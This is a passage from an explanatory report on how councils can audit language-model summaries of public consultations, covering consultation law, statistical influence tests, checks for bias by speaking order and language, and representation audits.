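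Publishing scores also encourages people to write for a higher score. Participants may add unusual requests if the score rewards points that nobody else made, and campaigns may send more letters if it rewards volume, which AI makes easy. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* reports that some coordinated campaigns already submit hundreds of near-identical AI-generated responses. With individual scores, a campaign could try several versions of a letter and use the highest-scoring one next time. Zaghouani expects scores based on regeneration to be harder to manipulate than scores based on similarity, because changing a statement is harder than writing something that resembles it.

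Withholding individual scores wouldn't end the gaming. *Very important case law on consultation* (East Devon Watch, 2018) reproduces the Consultation Institute's prediction, made after a court ruling that year, that campaigners would write responses nobody could easily summarise and ask for assurances that decision-makers would read them. Group credit can also be gamed. If every group gets equal weight, 30 people who agree to vote identically might form a separate group and earn as much credit as a group of 240.

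### What the law owes a respondent

Another reason for group credit is that officials have to consider people's arguments but don't owe each person a separate account. English and US law support much of this, but an opinion group is not the same as an argument.

English courts apply four requirements known as the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case in which a judge quashed Brent council's decision to close two schools. An authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the product of the consultation into account. The UK Supreme Court endorsed all four in Moseley, but it decided that case on what Haringey council had told residents, not on how the council had treated their replies.

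Authorities must take responses into account, but they don't have to answer each respondent. The Moseley judgment quotes an earlier ruling that an authority need not publicise every submission it receives. Officials can also work from summaries, although Local Government Lawyer's *Who needs to know what?* cautions that the summaries mustn't be too selective. Even a successful claimant may gain little. The court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful but declined to order a new one, because by then the scheme would have been running for two years.

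Yet ignoring a single response can make a decision unlawful. *Stephenson v Secretary of State for Housing and Communities and Local Government* (2019) was a High Court challenge to government support for fracking. According to Drill or Drop's *Campaigners win court challenge over government support for fracking* (2019), Mr Justice Dove found that the government had never considered scientific evidence from the campaign group Talk Fracking. He held that this was unlawful because the evidence was relevant to the decision the government had said it was making. The response mattered because of its content, regardless of how many people sent it. Sharpe Pritchard's *Lessons in public consultation* describes another challenge, to a low-traffic neighbourhood in south London, which succeeded because Lambeth council had not considered responses conscientiously.

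US federal law requires a fuller reply. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that proposes a rule must generally invite comments, consider the relevant material it receives, and publish a concise general statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The US Supreme Court confirmed in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015) that agencies must respond to significant comments. A federal appeals court had described these in Home Box Office v. FCC (1977) as comments that raise relevant points which, if true and adopted, would require a change to the proposed rule. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court temporarily barred the Environmental Protection Agency from enforcing an air-pollution plan against its challengers, because the agency had probably failed to answer an objection about what would happen if some states dropped out of the plan.

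In federal rulemaking, an agency must respond to a serious flaw even if only one letter identifies it, though it can answer ten thousand copies of the same letter with one paragraph. It has to address the flaw, but the person who raised it has no right to a personal reply. This duty wouldn't cover a town's consultation such as the one in Bowling Green.

Both duties resemble a coverage score, in which the hundredth person to make a point adds nothing. They support organising replies by *argument*. A group of 60 people who vote alike may make dozens of different arguments, and the supporters of any one argument may be spread across several groups. A group credit of 0.30 therefore doesn't show that anyone considered the scientific evidence that one member attached. The Consultation Institute recommends counting every identical campaign email but aggregating the content, which keeps the level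 of support separate from the argument.

Individual scores wouldn't prove compliance either, because influence differs from consideration. An official who reads an objection, thinks about it carefully and rejects it for good reasons has met the English duty, even if the objection has no influence on the statement. A model can also change a sentence because of a reply that no official reads. The Consultation Institute argues that decision-makers haven't conscientiously considered the responses if they rely on an AI summary that omits or misrepresents what people said. The institute sells consultation training and its view isn't a court ruling, but the fracking case makes that view plausible when a summary leaves out relevant evidence.

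### Accountability to a person, a group or the public

Lord Wilson and Lord Reed agreed on the result in Moseley but disagreed about the purpose of the council's duty. According to the court's press summary of *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), Lord Wilson based the duty on fairness, while Lord Reed thought this particular duty existed to ensure public participation in the council's decision. Lord Wilson wanted partly to avoid the sense of injustice that a person subject to the decision might otherwise feel. An organiser has to make a similar choice about whom influence scores are for.

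*Accountability to a person* means telling a participant what happened to her reply. She may want to know whether the model received it, whether its points appear in the statement and, if they don't, why not. She can't learn any of this from group credit.

Some respondents get more individual attention than others. A UK government announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, describes a tool that sorted responses into themes in about two hours for £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking its results. The team also reviewed responses from "stakeholders" by hand and in detail. This makes sense if they submitted long technical evidence, but an ordinary resident may make an equally important point in a short reply. People can sometimes read every response. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a government consultation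 on high-risk uses of AI in which staff used AI to help summarise the submissions, but people still read and checked them all.

*Accountability to a group* means showing people who share a view how the statement treated it. Group credit can help if members recognise the group as theirs, for example when the organiser defines it as everyone who opposes the bus lane. If these opponents make up 20% of participants but receive 5% of the credit, they have good reason to ask for an explanation. Credit is less useful when it goes to a cluster of people with similar votes but no clear common position, since they may not know what the credit refers to.

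*Accountability to the public* includes people who didn't take part but will be affected by the decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists being understandable to non-participants as one quality of a good democratic process. Group credit is most useful for this purpose. A table of five groups with their sizes and scores is easy to read, and it can show that one side dominated the statement without identifying individuals, provided that no group is very small. It can't show that a developer supplied the passage on access roads, so the public would depend on the organiser to check for that separately.

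Ovadya and colleagues also classify democratic processes by how much power they have, from level 0, where an authority decides alone, to level 5, where it hands over a whole area of decision-making. Most consultations would be at level 1, because their results inform an authority that remains free to interpret them. A group could therefore receive most of the credit for a statement that the authority then sets aside. Zaghouani considers AI-supported deliberation inappropriate where participants have no real influence over the outcome, and warns against "extracting the appearance of consent". Influence scores could add to that appearance if participants thought that credit for the text meant influence over the decision.

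## How can one participant's influence still be checked?

A council that publishes only group credit can still test one person's influence if she asks. It runs the statement-writing process many times with her reply and many times without it, then compares the average scores. This takes much less computation than scoring everybody because it estimates one leave-one-out influence instead of 300.

### A test on request

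The number of runs depends on the generation noise and on how small an effect the council wants to detect. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of scores between runs on the same input, and let $d$ be the smallest effect of interest. Each arm of the test, one with her reply and one without it, needs about

$$\frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a true effect of size $d$ four times out of five. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are noisy. The table assumes $s = 0.05$, as in the earlier Monte Carlo examples, and 300 participants on GPT-6 Sol.

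| Effect to detect | Runs per arm | Cost of both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 4,400 | $540 |
| 0.01 | 390 | $49 |
| 0.05 | 16 | $2 |

When 300 people share a total of 1, the average Shapley value is about 0.003. A two-dollar test can therefore detect the influence of someone like the resident who proposed the night bus, but not that of a typical participant. The large test costs about $70 rather than $540, because the same prompt is used thousands of times in each arm and most of the input qualifies for the discount on reused text. A council that expects several complaints can also generate a large set of statements from the full group once and reuse it for every comparison. Each complaint then needs only the arm without the complainant's reply, with half as many runs in that arm.

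If the complaint concerns one point, counting the runs that mention it may be more useful than a score. The night-bus proposer may only want to know whether the statement mentions the bus because of her. If the bus appears in 60% of runs with her reply and 20% of runs without it, about 20 runs of each kind give 80% power to detect the difference. These runs cost about $2.50.

A council can also test for any change in meaning. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, generate equal numbers of outputs from an original prompt and a changed one, then convert them to embeddings. They compare the similarity among the original outputs with the similarity between the original outputs and those from the changed prompt. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they shuffle the outputs between the two groups many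 times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

In one experiment by Rauba and colleagues, telling GPT-4 to answer a healthcare question as a doctor or a nurse made no detectable difference, while telling it to answer as a comedian did. With the smaller Gemma-2-9B, the doctor instruction made a detectable difference and the comedian instruction didn't. Rauba and colleagues call their paper conceptual and want stronger evidence from other fields. They also found changes harder to detect in longer prompts, which is a concern here because one reply makes up about a third of one per cent of a prompt containing 300 people's replies.

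All these tests require the council to have kept the exact prompt, the order of the opinions, the model version and the settings. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the test will measure a different system. The council should also choose the score, the effect size and the number of runs before it starts. An analyst who keeps adding runs until the result looks right will get false alarms more often than the nominal 5% of the time.

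### What a null result means

Suppose the council tests C with 16 runs per arm, and the average score is 0.01 higher with her reply. The 95% confidence interval for her influence runs from about −0.025 to 0.045. An influence of 0.05 is therefore unlikely, but the result is compatible with 0.03, which is nine times the average share. The council should tell her the interval and not say that her reply made no difference, because the test didn't show that.

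As Rauba and colleagues note, a null result from the embedding test means only that the test detected no shift in the similarity scores. The two arms could still differ in a way that barely affects the embeddings.

A asked for the bus lane along with many others, so a null result is expected, and she can't tell from it whether the model used her reply or missed it. A second test can help, in which the council removes all the other supporters of the bus lane from *both* arms, then compares the statements with and without A.

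- If the bus lane appears only when A's reply is present, the model can use what she wrote, and repetition explains the first result.
- If it appears in both arms, the model proposes the lane by default or infers it from other replies.
- If it appears in neither, the model may have overlooked her reply, or it may leave out requests that only one person makes.

The council can tell the last two explanations apart by replacing A's reply with a plainly worded request for a bus lane. If the new statement mentions the lane, her original wording was probably why it was left out.

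Repeated testing creates false alarms. If 20 people with no influence each ask for a test at the 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will look significant. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% for each of the 20. Detecting an effect of 0.05 then takes about 30 runs per arm instead of 16, which still costs only about $4 per person.

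### Groups that people define themselves

People who suspect that the statement neglected them can also ask to be tested as a group. Suppose 30 parents from one primary school who wrote in together account for 0.1 of the score. By the same formula, about four runs per arm are enough, costing under 50 cents. If each parent made a separate and equal contribution to that 0.1, testing one of them would take about 3,500 runs per arm. If they all asked for the same crossing, removing one parent at a time might show no effect, however many runs the council paid for.

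Four runs per arm are too few in practice, though, because they give a poor estimate of the noise. If the standard deviation estimated from the eight scores is 0.05, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.11. At 0.11, the council would need 19 runs per arm. The formula also assumes the noise is known in advance. A standard t-test, which estimates it from the data, has only about 65% power with four runs per arm and needs six to exceed 80%. Twenty runs per arm cost about $2.40, so there is little reason to use fewer.

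Removing the 30 parents also shortens the prompt by a tenth, which might change the statement regardless of who is removed. The council can check this by separately removing several random sets of 30 participants and comparing the results with those from removing the parents.

Self-defined groups avoid some problems of groups found by an algorithm. The parents know what they have in common, and they can appoint someone to speak for them. But people who choose a group after seeing the results can search for one that seems to have been neglected, so the rule for who belongs, such as "everyone who mentioned the school", needs to be written down before the test begins. People who share an identity may also disagree. If half the parents raise an endorsement score and the other half lower it by the same amount, their joint influence is zero.

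### Random audits

Complaints come only from people who suspect a problem and have time to pursue it. A person whose reply was lost may never complain if the statement mentions her request because her neighbours made it too. Random checks don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If a software fault drops 20 of 300 replies, comparing 40 randomly chosen replies with the log of what reached the model gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missing replies.

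It is harder to find out whether a model gives too little weight to certain kinds of reply. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* looked for such patterns in 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates. It used the speaker-by-speaker check described earlier, comparing each speech with what the summary attributed to its speaker. Gemma3 and Phi-4, both small models, left out many speakers from the middle of a debate entirely and represented those at the end best. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Speaking order had much less effect on GPT-5's summaries.

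Other studies found no effect of order. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) ran 195 statistical tests on the position of inputs in news summaries, and none was significant. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent pattern when two models summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 public comments. These comments resemble consultation replies more than parliamentary speeches do, but two models are a small sample. Councils should test the system they use, especially if they list replies in order of arrival, because late replies then always come last.

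Lateness is the easiest of these to test. The analyst takes a random sample of replies, places each one at the start, middle and end of the prompt, and counts how often its distinctive requests reach the statement. Each reply's wording stays the same, so only the position can explain a difference.

The effect of language is harder to check, because people who write in a second language may also ask for different things. In the parliamentary study, the two Claude models represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. This happened even when the summaries used official English translations, and the researchers suspect the translations had already lost some of the content. Comparing real speakers can't separate these causes.

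Matched rewriting can. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of language models that review scientific papers, used prompts that ask a model to rewrite a text in native or non-native academic English. The instructions require it to keep every fact, technical term and citation, and roughly the same length. A council could adapt them as follows:

1. Draw 170 replies at random and add the same new request to each, such as a drinking fountain in the park.
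2. Write each reply in two versions, one in standard English and one in the style of a non-native writer, with identical content.
3. Generate one statement from the full set of opinions for each version.
4. Compare how often the fountain appears.

If the true rates are 60% for standard English and 45% for non-native English, this design has about 80% power. The 340 statements cost about $21. A person needs to check a sample of the rewritten replies, since a model may drop details or caricature non-native writing. A useful second test would be to correct the language of real non-native replies and see whether their requests appear more often.

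The effect of a reply's length is harder to isolate. A longer version usually adds reasons or examples, so the analyst can't tell whether the model responded to the length or to the added content. Padding a short reply with polite filler isolates length, but few people write that way.

Spoken comments have to be transcribed, which adds another possible source of error. VoicesView, a tool that summarises public comments at US council meetings, transcribes recordings automatically. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) notes that earlier research found higher transcription error rates for Black speakers than for White speakers. An audit of spoken comments should therefore compare transcripts with recordings before testing the model that writes the statement.

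An audit can find a discount without showing how to remove it. In the parliamentary study, telling the models to give every speaker equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries by theme substantially reduced that bias, but some languages and parties were still at a disadvantage. The council therefore has to repeat the audit after any change.

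### Tracing a reply and challenging a group

Most people who ask about their influence probably want to know first what happened to their reply. A council can give each participant a short record that confirms the reply reached the model, lists the requests the software found in it, and shows the claim in the statement that best matches each request. The participant can correct the list if the software misread the reply. If no claim matches a request, the council can give a reason, such as a lack of space or a request outside its powers.

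The claim-tracing scores described earlier supply the matches for all 300 people for about $0.66, though they measure support rather than cause. VoicesView's summaries cite the video of each comment, so readers can check the source directly. Zaghouani proposes a search that participants can start from their own replies and any reader can start from a clause. He would combine similarity scores with regeneration and show a confidence level for each link. He estimates that computing would cost $8 for 500 participants. On Sol, $8 would pay for only about 80 statements based on all 500 opinions, so his system could use regeneration to test a few doubtful links but not everyone's influence.

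Researchers can also trace a participant's input beyond the statement to the decision. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments on US federal rules to individual provisions, claims and agency responses. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted wording from commenters 11% to 26% of the time. The shared wording suggests influence, although several people may have used the same phrase.

A participant may object to the opinion group she was placed in rather than to the text. Zaghouani's rules cover challenges to clauses, so a council that reports group credit needs a separate procedure for challenges to groups. If the grouping is based on votes, the council can show her the votes used to place her, the votes typical of her group, and how often she stayed with the same people when the analyst deleted votes at random and clustered again. It can also reverse each of her votes in turn to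 see whether she would change groups. If she cast only seven votes, one mistaken tap could change her group.

If the council recorded a participant's vote wrongly, it can correct the vote and repeat the clustering. If her votes are right but she is close to the boundary between groups, it can mark her as borderline or leave her out of the group's description. It seems better to leave the algorithm's groups alone and offer people who reject their assigned group a test of one they define themselves. Letting people move freely between groups would be simpler, but a campaign could use this to take over a small group.

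### Checking representation

Influence tests can't show whether the statement reflects people's views. The simplest check is to ask participants to rate it, but many won't reply, and nobody can ask them to rate hundreds of alternative versions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tried to automate these ratings. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about public policy and everyday technology. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of subsets of the opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary and compared it with another. The ratings included how far the summary represented their perspective.

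The researchers used 3,600 of these judgements to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's ratings. Each prediction takes about 0.03 seconds, so checking a summary for 300 participants takes about nine seconds. On the other 900 judgements, its predictions of representativeness had a rank correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 when given five examples. DeliberationJudge's correlation fell to 0.20 on two questions that were not in its training data, about phones in schools and flexible working, and most consultations will also ask questions that were not in it. At that accuracy, its predictions can't settle one person's complaint, though averages over many people may still reveal a pattern.

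DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Their overall averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of model made a modest difference. The disadvantage for self-reported minority opinions was up to 0.08 on the tariff question and about 0.02 on the question about how AI changes people's lives. A second method, which used an algorithm to detect unusual texts, found an average gap of 0.036 across all ten questions, or about 0.3 points on the five-point scale that people used.

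The gap was about 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size, so the small number of minority opinions doesn't explain it. Part of it could still come from DeliberationJudge, which may judge unusual opinions less accurately because it saw few of them in training. The two methods also picked out largely different people, with an overlap of under 10%, so a council that wants to know how minorities fared should both look for unusual replies and ask people whether they feel outnumbered. Participants' own ratings would be better evidence than predictions. If those ratings have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a gap of 0.3 with 80% power would take about 175 people in each group, according to the formula for the with-and-without test.

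### Testing for neglected groups without naming them

To compare opinion groups, self-defined groups or minorities, somebody must decide in advance who belongs together. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Question the Questions* by checking every large enough set of people with a shared preference. They studied deliberative polls, in which participants discuss a topic in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts, which has time for only a few.

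Their test uses *justified representation*, the committee-election rule described earlier. Suppose $n$ participants propose questions and a moderator picks a slate $W$ of $k$ questions. A group of $n/k$ people is large enough to deserve one of the $k$ places. Let $u_i(q)$ be how much person $i$ values question $q$, and let $v_i(W)$ be the value of that person's favourite question in the slate. The slate fails if there is a group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people and a proposed question $q$ such that

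$$\min_{i \in S} u_i(q) > \max_{i \in S} v_i(W).$$

Every member of the group values $q$ more than any member values anything in the slate. The audit finds the largest group with this complaint and divides its size by $n/k$. The slate passes if the result is below 1, and lower results are better.

For a given question and level of value, the analyst only has to count the people who value the question above that level and the slate at or below it. This avoids checking every possible group, which would be as infeasible as scoring every coalition. The only levels that need checking are the $n$ values of $v_i(W)$. With some sorting, the running time grows as $mn \log n$ for $m$ proposed questions. For 300 people and 300 questions, a laptop should finish almost immediately.

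De and colleagues applied the audit to 12 panels from three deliberative polls, one on US democratic reform and two on AI. Each panel had 48 to 293 proposed questions and room for 7 to 11 of them. The researchers estimated how much a participant valued a question by how similar its embedding was to that of the participant's own question.

| How the questions were chosen | Range of results | Panels below 1 |
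|---|---|---|
| At random, average of 100 slates | 1.08 to 1.46 | 0 of 12 |
| By the moderator | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| Written by GPT-4o, average of 100 slates | 0.55 to 1.05 | 9 of 12 |
| Written by GPT-4o, best of 100 slates | 0.28 to 0.58 | 12 of 12 |
| Best selection from participants' own questions | 0.24 to 0.53 | 12 of 12 |

In the moderators' worst case, a result of 2.23 means that about 60 people would have preferred one question to all 11 that the experts answered, when 27 people were enough for it to deserve a place. The average GPT-4o slate did better than the moderator's in 10 of the 12 panels. Generating 100 slates and keeping the best one helped a lot, which suggests that a council should audit several candidate statements before it publishes one.

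The main weakness is that the researchers estimated what participants value from embeddings, without asking them which questions they preferred. The embeddings were fairly good at recognising duplicate questions in a separate dataset, and slates chosen with one embedding model also passed when the researchers used another. The estimates would be less reliable in a consultation, where embeddings can fail to distinguish opponents of a proposal from its supporters. It would be safer to use votes, or claim-tracing scores that record opposition separately.

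An audit of a collective statement would treat its claims as the slate and participants' requests as the alternatives. Suppose a statement has ten claims, and 40 of the 300 participants want longer library hours, which it doesn't mention. The threshold is 300/10, or 30. If the statement contains little that any of the 40 asked for, the result is 40/30, or 1.33, and the statement fails, even though the 40 are spread across several opinion groups. But if 15 of them also wanted a bus lane and are content with the statement's claim about it, only 25 remain and the statement passes, although 40 participants still want longer library hours.

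### Costs and remedies

The table assumes 300 participants and prices on Sol. It leaves out staff time, which will usually cost more than the model.

| Check | Model cost | What it can detect | What a complainant learns | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With-and-without test | $2 for an effect of 0.05, $540 for 0.003 | One person's unusual influence | A range for her own influence | An explanation, or a closer look at her reply |
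| Self-defined group | about $2.40 | Joint influence, even if members repeat each other | Whether her group changed the statement | A missing point added to the text |
| Random audit | about $21 per comparison | Discounts for style or position | Whether replies like hers get less weight | A changed process and a new statement |
| Trace to claims | $0.66 for everyone | Lost, misread or unmatched replies | Where her points appear | A corrected record or a reworded clause |
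| Challenge to a group | almost nothing | Wrong votes, borderline members | Why the algorithm put her there | A corrected vote or a borderline label |
| Predicted ratings | almost nothing | Average gaps between kinds of people | Little about her own case | A review of minority views |
| Justified representation | about $2 | Any large enough group that was left out | Whether enough people share her complaint | A claim added or replaced |

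The trace is the best place to start because it takes little work and can reveal the errors that are easiest to fix. If a reply never reached the model, the council should include it without asking the participant to prove that it would have mattered. The with-and-without test suits disputes about cause that remain after the trace.

After a complaint, the council should edit only the disputed clause, because writing a new statement could drop other claims by chance. If the published text has 20 claims and each has a 95% chance of appearing again in a new run, the new version would lose one claim on average, and that claim's supporters could then complain. After the edit, the council can run the trace again to confirm that it hasn't removed anybody else's point. If a random audit finds a systematic discount, however, a single edit can't repair it, because the fault affects the whole text.

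Remedies also have to come before the decision. Zaghouani suggests answering challenges within four hours and passing unresolved ones to a human facilitator. He would allow each person three challenges per round and people in small groups up to two more. These rules are untested. A council whose consultation lasts months could allow more time for answers.

Some complaints will be about another participant's influence. If a test shows that the passage on access roads depends almost entirely on the developer's reply, deleting the passage may remove useful information. The council could instead name the developer as the source and ask an independent engineer to check the passage.
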